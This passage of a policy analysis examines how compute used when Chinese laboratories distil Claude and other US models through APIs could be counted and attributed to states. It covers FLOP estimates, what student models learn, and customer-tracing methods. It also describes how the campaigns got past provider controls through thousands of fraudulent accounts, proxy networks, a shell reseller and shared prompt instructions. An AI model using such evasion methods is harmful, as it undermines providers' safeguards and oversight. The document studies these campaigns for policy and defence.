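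Restrictions also don't show how much compute a rival has used in total. A state that blocks most of a rival's purchases knows which accounts it closed, but not how much compute the rival obtained through the ones it missed. Parties to a treaty with equal limits would therefore have no totals to compare. They could still combine the two methods by restricting access to the few strongest models and counting the output that laboratories buy from other models as training data. The restrictions would cover small, valuable sets of answers that would barely change the count, and the count would cover large lawful purchases.

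## How much compute and capability pass through an API

Counting the compute used to answer API requests achieves little if the answers take very little compute, and restricting API sales achieves little if the laboratories buying the answers can teach their models very little with them. The best figures come from Anthropic, which has published counts of traffic that it attributes to Chinese laboratories and tried to stop.

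### What Anthropic counted

In its February 2026 disclosure, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a prompt and its reply) to three laboratories: MiniMax with over 13 million, Moonshot with over 3.4 million and DeepSeek with over 150,000.

MiniMax concentrated on coding and on using software tools in multi-step tasks. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot wanted similar skills, along with data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade answers against a marking scheme. Such grades are useful in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on repeated attempts at a task. For politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek also collected answers that would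 pass Chinese censorship.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. In June it told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had made more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gave Alibaba's total for May to July as over 151 million. The two periods overlap, so adding the figures would count some exchanges twice. The September report also attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, 12.1 million to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Zhipu and 400,000 to Xiaomi. The report's five totals come to about 190 million.

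Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They wanted examples of software engineering and other long tasks, and Anthropic says they used the results to train three generations of Qwen models. Zhipu targeted cybersecurity skills before releasing GLM-5.3, but it collected most of the answers from another US company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them.

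All these counts come from Anthropic, which published totals and examples without the logs behind them. The company wants to stop competitors from copying its models, and it supports US chip controls, which it says distillation undermines. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report appears in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). According to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of systematically mining US models since 2024. This makes it more likely that the campaigns happened, but the agencies' warning came out two days before Anthropic's September totals and doesn't verify them.

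Some of the exchanges are hard to classify in an account of compute used for training data. Most of Zhipu's exchanges cleaned up reasoning text that it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, returned Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges for training, so a single call could both answer a customer and produce training data. SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. The provider had already used that compute to answer someone else's request, so anyone compiling a national account would have to decide whether to reassign it to the buyer's state when the answer is resold.

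### The compute behind 16 million exchanges

Serving compute equals the number of exchanges times the tokens per exchange times the FLOP per token. Anthropic published only the number of exchanges.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the openly published language model Olmo 3, suggests 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. These exchanges are far longer than ordinary chat because a programming task can include whole files of code. By his figures, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have processed 150 to 400 billion tokens.

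Anthropic doesn't disclose Claude's size. If Claude uses 200 billion parameters for each token, which is within the range that Epoch AI gave for GPT-4o, it needs 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. With 25,000 tokens per exchange, the February campaigns took

16 million × 25,000 × 4 × 10^11 = 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

Each exchange takes 10^16 FLOP, or 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for a 500-token answer.

An Nvidia H100 running at about 30% of its rated speed performs 3 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second. At that speed, the work takes about 148,000 chip-hours, or eight days on 758 H100s, just enough to exceed the threshold in the US remote-access rule. At the 10% of rated speed that Epoch AI assumed, the same chips would take more than three weeks. The H100 is only a unit of measure, since Anthropic may have used other chips.

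The estimate could easily be off by a factor of ten. With 2,500 tokens per exchange the total falls to 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and with 250,000 it rises to 1.6 × 10^24. A tenfold error in the FLOP per token has the same effect. If both inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the true total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^21 to 1.6 × 10^25. Lambert's range for tokens and Epoch AI's range of 100 to 400 billion active parameters give a narrower but still tenfold spread, from 3.2 × 10^22 to 3.2 × 10^23.

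The method probably overstates the compute used in long sessions. A program working through a coding task resends the conversation so far with every request, and a provider can store its earlier calculations for the repeated part instead of redoing them. But Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service, and the same laboratories may also have bought a good deal from OpenAI, Google and others.

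The table uses the same 10^16 FLOP per exchange for the later campaigns and compares each campaign's total with a training run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold at which New York and California treat a model as a frontier model.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Serving compute (FLOP) | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories, disclosed in February | 16 million | 1.6 × 10^23 | 0.16% |
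| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 1.5 × 10^24 | 1.5% |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 2.3 × 10^23 | 0.23% |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 1.2 × 10^23 | 0.12% |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 × 10^22 | 0.03% |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 0.4 million | 4 × 10^21 | 0.004% |

All of these are small next to a frontier training run, but a limit might still have to account for Alibaba's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts the training compute of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating the answers Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have taken more than a third of that. It would also have taken more compute than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty allows for any single training run, although the draft doesn't count serving compute.

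Spread over three months, Alibaba's traffic would have required about 630 H100s running at 30% of rated speed, or 1,900 at 10%. If an operator converted API calls into the average number of chips used, the result could therefore be above or below the US threshold, depending on how efficiently its chips ran.

Honest projects can use even more. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Olmo 3's developers used millions of GPU hours (a GPU is the chip most AI work runs on) to produce synthetic data. Research grants and cloud credits covered the time, and the developers could not have afforded the equivalent chips. He describes distillation as "a shortcut to more compute for anyone". A laboratory with money but few chips can pay for answers and use its own chips for training, a substitution that a territorial account of compute leaves out.

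### Adding a share of the teacher's training

A consumption account could also charge the customer's state for a share of Claude's training, in proportion to use. With token counts, that share is

campaign tokens ÷ lifetime tokens × training compute

Suppose the teacher model took 10^26 FLOP to train and processes 10^15 tokens before its developer retires it. The February campaigns used 4 × 10^11 tokens, or 0.04% of that total, so their share of the training compute is 4 × 10^22 FLOP. Including it raises the compute attributed to the campaigns by a quarter, from 1.6 × 10^23 to 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

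The lifetime total of 10^15 tokens is a guess. At 500 tokens each, ChatGPT's billion messages a day would take about five and a half years to reach it, and its developer would have replaced the model several times by then. At 25,000 tokens each, they would take 40 days. If the lifetime total were 10^14, the training share would be 4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice the serving compute. If it were 10^16, the share would be negligible. A tenfold change in the training compute would also change the share tenfold.

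Under the central assumptions, serving compute and the training share together come to 0.2% of the teacher's training run. The training share is also a poor measure of what a laboratory learned, because each answer's share shrinks as the teacher serves more tokens. Two equally good answers could have very different training shares because one came from a more popular model, although a student would learn the same from either.

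### What a student learns from a small dataset

Experiments show that a student model can learn a lot from very little text. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers used 10,750 training examples, a small dataset by industry standards. For comparison, Interconnects puts one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets at 20 billion tokens.

In the 2025 study *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with reasoning and answers from a Google Gemini model, selected 1,000 of them, and trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on those. The Qwen model's score on the AIME, a mathematics competition exam for strong American school students, rose from 27% to 50%. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s.

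When the researchers trained the same model on all 59,000 examples, it scored 53%, which on a 30-question exam is one question more than the 50% it scored with the 1,000 carefully chosen examples. With 1,000 random examples, it scored 37%. For this narrow skill, the choice of examples mattered much more than the number.

More data can help further. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen models, and Epoch AI estimates that this took around 4 billion tokens of text. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 79.8% for R1. The gap between this result and the *s1* model's can't all be due to the amount of data, since the teachers and training methods differed. But it is plausible that the first thousand good examples bring a large gain and that much more text adds a smaller one.

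Generating 4 billion tokens with R1 takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, since the model uses 37 billion parameters per token. One H100 running at 30% of its rated speed could do that in under 12 days. That much compute is less than a ten-thousandth of what was used to train R1, yet the 32-billion-parameter student scored within a few points of R1 on a hard exam.

The February campaigns collected up to 100 times as much text as this. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Lambert thinks the amount Moonshot and MiniMax collected could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, and he considers 200 billion tokens, ten times Olmo 3's 20 billion, a reasonable size for a fine-tuning dataset. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to make a negligible difference to its next model. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges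 than the September campaigns collected, but it doesn't publish the sizes or scores, so outsiders can't compare that result with the others.

### How much training compute this saves

Epoch AI has tried to express such gains as compute by estimating how much more pre-training a student would need to reach the same score without a teacher. For the R1 students, the estimate was several times as much on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Epoch AI suspects that the MATH result reflects the test more than the student's general ability.

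Broader evidence points to smaller savings. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other methods, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed in that case. OpenAI's "mini" models, distilled from its larger ones, probably have several times fewer parameters. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI concludes, while noting its doubts, that distillation can make a laboratory's compute several times as effective but probably can't make up for having a tenth as much.

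Even a modest saving in training compute would far exceed the serving compute. If a laboratory trains a model with as much compute as R1 took, 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and distillation makes it as good as one trained with three times as much, the laboratory saves 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 50 times the serving compute behind all the February campaigns and about five times that behind Alibaba's. If distillation improved efficiency by 4%, the saving would roughly equal the February total.

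A state that wants to limit what a rival can build would learn little from how much compute is used to serve the rival's API requests. The figure is more useful to a state that wants every operation counted in someone's total.

### What text alone doesn't pass on

A student's size limits how much it can take in. DeepSeek's distilled models show this, in scores that Epoch AI collected:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
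|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. A laboratory that trains a student on outputs bought from a foreign model therefore still needs enough compute at home to train and run a fairly large model.

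Students also learn some things better than others. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that involve recalling a lot of facts. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated the students' replies as competitive with ChatGPT's, but the students had mostly picked up its style. In targeted tests, they closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training data didn't cover well.

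Anthropic disagrees with that finding, at least for current models. It argues that general reasoning supports almost every task, so a student that learns it also improves on subjects outside its training data. In its own research, distillation helped a student with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training text contained little about them. The findings may differ because the 2023 students learned from short chat replies, while today's laboratories want long records of reasoning. But Gudibande and colleagues published their tests, while Anthropic, which has a reason to stress the danger, reports only its conclusion.

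Reinforcement learning is the hardest part of training to buy through an API. Developers of the best models rely on it heavily, and most of the compute it uses goes to producing the student's own attempts. Lambert argues that another model's answers can't replace these attempts, because the student is meant to learn from its own mistakes. A provider's model can grade the attempts, as DeepSeek apparently had Claude do. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that this improves the student much, because grades from a model are messy and using the strongest models for every attempt would cost too much. He thinks distillation matters mainly in supervised fine-tuning, where the student copies good examples, and in the training just before it.

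On-policy distillation combines the two. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher gives feedback on every token instead of a single score at the end. In Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3 (2025), a student with 8 billion parameters scored 55.0% on the AIME after learning from the teacher's finished answers. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4%. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that on-policy distillation took about a tenth as many chip-hours as reinforcement learning.

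Alibaba could do this because it owned both models. The method normally needs the teacher's scores for possible next tokens, which commercial APIs seldom provide in full. API customers get finished text, which was the weakest of the three options in Alibaba's test. Researchers at Microsoft have since reported a version that works with text alone, so this restriction may not last. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, a paper by Apple researchers, found that the teacher's feedback was much more useful on answers the student got wrong than on those it got right, where it tended to become noisy.

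Interconnects describes many cases in which answers from a particular teacher model unexpectedly lowered a student model's performance, and calls choosing and mixing the data a research problem. Two laboratories that buy the same answers may therefore get very different results, which is another reason FLOP are a poor measure of the gain.

### The dispute over Chinese progress

Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, but Reuters' sources disagree about how much distillation contributed. A US official who knew of the July talks in Chengdu said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two other people said it was only one reason, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both accounts appear in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. All three people have an interest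 in the answer, since the official's government is considering sanctions and the developers would prefer credit for their own work.

Anthropic takes a position between the two, writing in February that the laboratories' advances depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Sobolik, a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank in the US, reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios similarly attributed Moonshot's capability in part to distillation.

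Evidence from outside the governments and companies is thinner, and most of it points to a smaller role for distillation. If Epoch AI's several-fold estimate is right, distillation is important but not the whole explanation. Lambert thinks Anthropic is right to be concerned but doesn't consider distillation crucial to Chinese laboratories' post-training. He also thinks a student model can overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely, he thinks, because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. If he is right, distillation could help a laboratory catch up and then move ahead through its own work. The Shanghai researchers worried instead that relying on distillation would leave developers waiting for somebody else's next breakthrough.

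Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that nobody knows enough to say how much distillation contributes to a model's quality. He points out that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in the February disclosure, yet its models are among China's strongest. This was a good point when he wrote it in July, but in September Anthropic attributed 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July, about 80 times the February figure. The comparison also covered only Claude, and OpenAI had separately accused DeepSeek of collecting its models' answers. Still, DeepSeek had built strong models before that traffic, so his doubt about a simple link between exchanges and quality remains partly justified. He suggests that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test how much distillation contributes and whether open-weight models would help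 as much.

Other analysts want to act before anyone settles the question. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, concedes that training on a teacher model's answers doesn't always improve the student model and may not help with reinforcement learning. It still recommends a precautionary response because of the potential harm. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of US models they distil, just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. On this view, even a small advantage could grow, and today's compute figures would be a poor guide to the eventual effect. That depends on how much AI speeds up AI research in laboratories with few chips, since running many AI researchers also takes a lot of compute.

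Recent delays at Chinese developers offer a rough test of how much they rely on distillation, since providers have made it harder. A source blamed safeguards for part of the delay to GLM-5.5, Z.AI's planned flagship with about 3 trillion parameters, and said that new US limits on overseas computing could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. The US rule took effect only on 19 November, so it probably explains little of the delay before then. This suggests that Z.AI had been counting on answers from outside models, although large training projects often run late for ordinary reasons.

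Z.AI's other release that month, GLM-5.4, supports the developers' side of the argument. It builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and Z.AI says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is true, some of the progress comes from engineering. But Z.AI is describing its own product, and its claim doesn't rule out that the training data included another model's answers.

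Moonshot's reaction to the safeguards is perhaps better evidence that developers gain from distillation. The company denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation, but a person familiar with its work told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its development. The person also said that Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta because training data from Anthropic and OpenAI was becoming harder to get (etnet, *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施*, 2026). Moonshot would have had little reason to start distilling other companies' models if it had gained little from distillation.

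Moonshot also depends on overseas computing. Another source in the same report estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027 if Moonshot lost all of that computing, because what is available within China couldn't fill the gap. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. Both are also among the laboratories that Anthropic accuses of the largest campaigns, so it is hard to tell how much of their progress came from rented chips and how much from purchased answers.

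## Whether API calls can be traced to a state

A territorial account works even if nobody knows who sent a call, but the other approaches depend on identifying the customer. This can involve three tasks. Naming the customer account means matching a call to a customer record, which providers do automatically because they bill by the token. Naming the laboratory means finding the company that controls the customer account and that company's ultimate parent, whose headquarters determine the customer's state. Naming the purpose means finding out whether anyone trains a model on the answers. A full consumption account requires the laboratory's name, and an account limited to training data also requires the purpose.

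### What a provider's records prove

Providers collect most of their customer information to get paid or to stop abuse, so little of it bears directly on nationality.

| What the provider may hold | What it shows | Why it can point to the wrong state |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card or bank account | Who paid, and usually the bank's country | A foreign subsidiary may pay, or a thief may use the card |
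| Billing address | Where the customer wants its invoices | Many multinationals run their accounts office abroad |
| Internet address | Roughly where the connecting machine is | The machine may be a rented server or somebody else's relay |
| Signed contract | Which legal entity accepted the terms | The entity's parent may be in another country |
| Identity document | One person's nationality | A Chinese engineer may work for a Swiss laboratory |
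| Ownership records | The ultimate parent | Small customers rarely supply them, and a shell company can hide its owner |
| Pattern of use | Which accounts probably act together | It doesn't indicate a nationality by itself |

Only the ownership records directly provide the information a national account needs. The other items are more useful in combination. If a company's card, address and contract all point to Switzerland, the most likely source of error is a foreign parent company.

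A US government order in June 2026 showed how hard it is to sort users by nationality quickly. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and the only way to comply in time was to switch the models off for everyone, according to a software executive quoted in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). The order appears to be the control on API access that the Commerce Department imposed by letter that month. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the control.

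The executive doesn't work for Anthropic, and a national account would be easier because it would need only the location of the parent company's headquarters, regardless of the staff's nationalities, and the checks could be spread over months.

### The fraudulent accounts of 2026

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. The three laboratories it accused in February reached Claude through commercial proxy services and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

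Anthropic's September report describes similar networks. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and moved to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Some of these accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so correctly linking an account to one laboratory might explain only part of its traffic. Moonshot's requests came through 5,380 accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Assigning compute by apparent location would have wrongly attributed much of Moonshot's use to those two countries.

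Anthropic could count the tokens used by these accounts, but the account names did not identify the laboratories behind them. To find the laboratories, it compared IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure shared between accounts. Other companies that had seen the same actors on their own services confirmed some of the results.

The evidence Anthropic described in February was stronger for some laboratories than for others. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and found that details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. A match with a named employee is much stronger evidence than timing alone, since several developers might want coding examples in the same month.

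According to Exame, Anthropic could treat thousands of accounts as a single campaign because all of Alibaba's requests repeated the same instruction. The shared instruction didn't identify who ran the campaign, so connecting it to Alibaba was a separate step.

The warning US agencies issued on 8 September is a partial check on the companies named in Anthropic's report two days later. The agencies listed DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Anthropic's report covered all of these except StepFun, and added Xiaomi and SenseTime. The lists may differ because the agencies described attacks on OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's models as well as Claude. The agencies probably used information from the providers, so their list is not fully independent.

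A national account would also require figures for how much compute each laboratory used, and a government held responsible for that use would want to see the evidence. Publishing Anthropic's logs would help others avoid detection, but an international inspectorate could examine them in confidence. It could do so even after the event, when a laboratory may already have released the model it was training.

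Nobody knows how much traffic such investigations miss. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claims, on early evidence, that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. This estimate presumably depends on campaigns Anthropic can recognise. It also measures harvested data, not compute, and a safeguard can make an answer less useful for training without reducing the compute used to produce it.

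### When honest records lead to the wrong state

Even if every customer gave its real name, the provider might not know who used the answers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their cloud customers, bill them, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that such sales rose from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026.

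Large resellers are a manageable problem because they are few and have their own contracts with the customers. A sensible rule would require the company that bills the customer to report who owns the customer, and the model provider to report the compute used per token. If both companies reported the full compute, the account would count it twice.

API calls can be harder to trace when they pass through another software company. Suppose a US company sells a coding assistant that sends its users' questions to Claude, and a programmer at a Japanese firm uses it. The model provider's customer is the US company, which may know the programmer only by an email address. A full consumption account should add the compute to Japan's total, so the software company would have to report its users as well.

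If an account covers only compute used to generate training data, API calls usually need to be traced only as far as the software company. If that company saves the answers and trains its own model on them, it counts as the laboratory, and the compute is attributed to its parent company's state. Otherwise, the answers were ordinary use, and the compute would still be attributed to the host.

Chains can also cross several countries. Anthropic found that one of the DeepSeek customers whose requests went to Claude was an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Under a full consumption account, the compute might count toward Russia, where the operator used the answers, or toward China, because DeepSeek bought them. Under the narrower account, it would count toward China if DeepSeek also trained on the answers. Anthropic's account records alone couldn't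 have revealed the Russian connection, which came from the contents of the requests, including live credentials for a Russian government database.

Assigning a multinational company's compute to its parent's state is easier when the company has one ultimate parent. If a Swiss group buys tokens under a single contract for laboratories in Zurich, Boston and Shanghai, all the compute counts toward Switzerland's total. A joint venture that French and Japanese companies own equally has no obvious parent, so the two states would have to agree on how to split its compute. If a US company bought the Swiss group in July, that year's calls before the sale would count toward Switzerland's total and later calls toward the US total.

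Resold conversations, like those SenseTime bought, involve no new computation. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how grey-market resellers serve students, professors, developers and hobbyists as well as AI laboratories. Chinese users can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because some resellers also sell logs of their customers' requests and answers to model developers.

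Suppose a reseller keeps a student's conversation with Claude and sells it to three laboratories in two countries. The provider's record correctly shows one call but not the later sales. Counting the compute again at each sale would count one computation four times. The simplest choice is to keep attributing the compute to the state assigned at the original call. It could instead be reassigned to the state of the first laboratory that trains on the conversation, but that laboratory would have to declare the purchase and somebody would have to identify the original call. By then, the compute may have permanently left the student's state.

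MiniMax appears to have run such a service itself. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious links to it, which sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the aim was to collect users' conversations for training, partly because the service offers no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's. This is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. An ownership check that relied on the shell company's statements would have missed MiniMax.

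### Checks that governments and providers already make

The United States already asks for the names of some remote users of chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, lets exporters seek case-by-case approval to send chips up to about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. Applicants must give the Bureau a list of intended remote users that are located in, or have their headquarters or ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

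The applicant must also describe how the company receiving the chips checks its customers to keep out military users, weapons programmes and companies under US trade restrictions. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant parts of the application.

This list would be only a starting point for a national account. It covers users who rent the machines themselves ("infrastructure as a service"), so it leaves out ordinary API customers. It contains the users intended at the time of the application, but not how much compute each will use. It would include a German company's Shanghai office because of its location and a Chinese company's Berlin office because of its parent, whereas a national account has to assign users by either location or parent company. It would omit a Swiss laboratory renting the same chips from Zurich.

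Another condition bars a chip recipient that rents out its machines from giving the prohibited users remote access, directly or indirectly, to "any algorithm trained on the AI commodities". This seems to cover models served through an API. The condition does not require counting other users' calls.

Perhaps few exporters have had to compile these lists. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) notes that the change covers only exports from the United States, and that China might not let its companies buy the chips. The customer checks in the November rule on remote access apply much more widely.

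In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software that the provider has not defined in advance. API customers normally use a model the provider has already chosen, so the proposal would seem to exclude model APIs.

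Model providers have added their own checks. Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would refuse service to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places it doesn't serve, such as China. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models through the API to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document.

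Anthropic's ownership test is close to what a national account needs, although a company with three equal owners in three countries could pass it and still not clearly belong to any one state. An identity document shows that a real person vouched for the organisation, but not who owns it, and that person may have lent their identity to somebody else.

Anthropic now also requires proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from an unsupported country, and bans accounts that fail the check. A well-disguised laboratory may never be checked, which makes the checks less useful for tracking who uses compute.

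Common standards might make the results easier to compare. The cybersecurity agency CISA has made recommendations to US developers on detecting distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The AI Cyber Defense Act would add voluntary standards. Both concern attacks, so neither would give providers a standard way to record honest customers' nationality.

### Counting without tracing every call

A national account of API use would not need to identify every caller if a few customers bought most of the model output. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its first public share sale, provides some evidence on this. Its five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue between January and September, and none accounted for more than 10%, according to ITPro. In 2025, two customers accounted for 12% each.

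Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the number of customers by spending over the 12 months to 30 September:

| Spending in 12 months | Number of customers |
|---|---|
| At least $10 million | About 250 |
| At least $1 million | More than 1,900 |
| At least $100,000 | More than 11,900 |

These figures show that reports from large customers would be practical, but not exactly how much use the reports would cover. The table implies minimum spending of about $5.2 billion, while Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Actual coverage is probably much higher than this comparison suggests, since many customers must spend well above their group's minimum. Revenue is only a rough guide to compute, because prices per token differ between models.

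Anthropic's prospectus seems to count the buyers behind the cloud companies as separate customers. Three cloud companies handled 48% of revenue, so at least one handled 16% or more, yet no customer accounted for more than 10%. This suggests Anthropic already receives some figures for individual customers from its resellers.

A threshold of about $1 million would be a reasonable starting point. According to Exame, text written by Claude Fable costs $50 per million tokens, so $1.25 million buys 25 billion tokens. If each token takes 4 × 10^11 FLOP, the figure used earlier for Claude, generating them takes 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring of training runs would begin under MIRI's draft treaty. Reading a prompt costs less per token than writing an answer, so a customer with long prompts could reach that level for less money. A threshold in tokens or FLOP would avoid this problem.

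Reports on large customers would miss fraud unless providers first grouped the accounts that act together. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. Even if each exchange used 25,000 tokens, all billed at Fable's price, the average account would have spent less than $1,000. If the accounts were grouped by laboratory, some laboratories would be very large customers.

Samples could cover the smaller accounts. An inspector would draw tokens at random from a provider's records, find the account behind each one and investigate its owner thoroughly. Drawing tokens instead of accounts gives heavy users a proportionally greater chance of selection. If a state's companies used a share p of all tokens, the typical error in an estimate from n independent draws would be

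√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 1,000 draws and a state whose true share is 1%, the typical error is about 0.3 percentage points, so 19 samples out of 20 would give an estimate between roughly 0.4% and 1.6%. With 10,000 draws, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. The sample would be much less precise for a state with a very small share.

A larger sample reduces only random error. If inspectors mistake a proxy for a real company in Singapore, they will make the same mistake in a larger sample. Sampling does let them spend a day on each account they select, which they could never do for millions.

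Some compute will remain impossible to assign to a state, and the account could show this openly. Suppose a provider's service uses 100 units of compute in a year. The provider confirms the parent companies behind 70 units, including 10 that belong to State A, and cannot confirm the other 30. State A's true use is then between 10 and 40 units. If a sample suggests that a tenth of the unconfirmed compute is State A's, the best estimate is 13 units.

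Publishing the amount of compute that can't be traced to a state is better than requiring providers to trace all of it. Under that requirement, a provider would probably fall back on billing addresses, producing figures that look exact but assign compute to the wrong states. Governments could also use the untraced amounts to identify providers that check their customers poorly.

### Privacy and cost

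The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* opposes broad customer checks on AI services. The institute, a libertarian US think tank, accepts checks in limited cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but thinks wider duties would hinder speech and innovation and create privacy risks. In its example, an AI laboratory has to ask a business customer how many of its accounts will do cybersecurity work and what that work involves. The institute argues that regulators could not easily separate risky tasks from routine ones, so the rules would probably cover ordinary work and discourage companies from doing it.

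An account of compute could avoid most of this because it would need the parent company and a token total, but no description of the work. The Cato Institute also recommends trying heavier penalties and better enforcement before customer checks, but this applies to illegal activity. A laboratory that buys answers with the provider's permission has broken no law, and better enforcement would not measure its use.

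Bank reporting rules illustrate both a benefit and a risk of fixed thresholds. US banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, which exempts small payments from the rule. But the threshold has not changed since the early 1970s, and inflation has pushed more and more ordinary transactions above it. An API threshold fixed in tokens could have a similar problem as customers use more tokens each year, so the parties would have to review it regularly.

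The objection is stronger when a provider tries to identify the purpose of calls. Xataka's *Anthropic ha pillado a China copiando Claude* (2026) argues that the September report revealed how much Anthropic can see of its customers' activity. In March, the company had introduced an undisclosed check for signs of Chinese users, including time zones and links to Chinese AI companies, which it withdrew after a researcher discovered it. A Chinese time-zone setting proves very little about a laboratory, since the user could be a student, a traveller or an employee of a German company.

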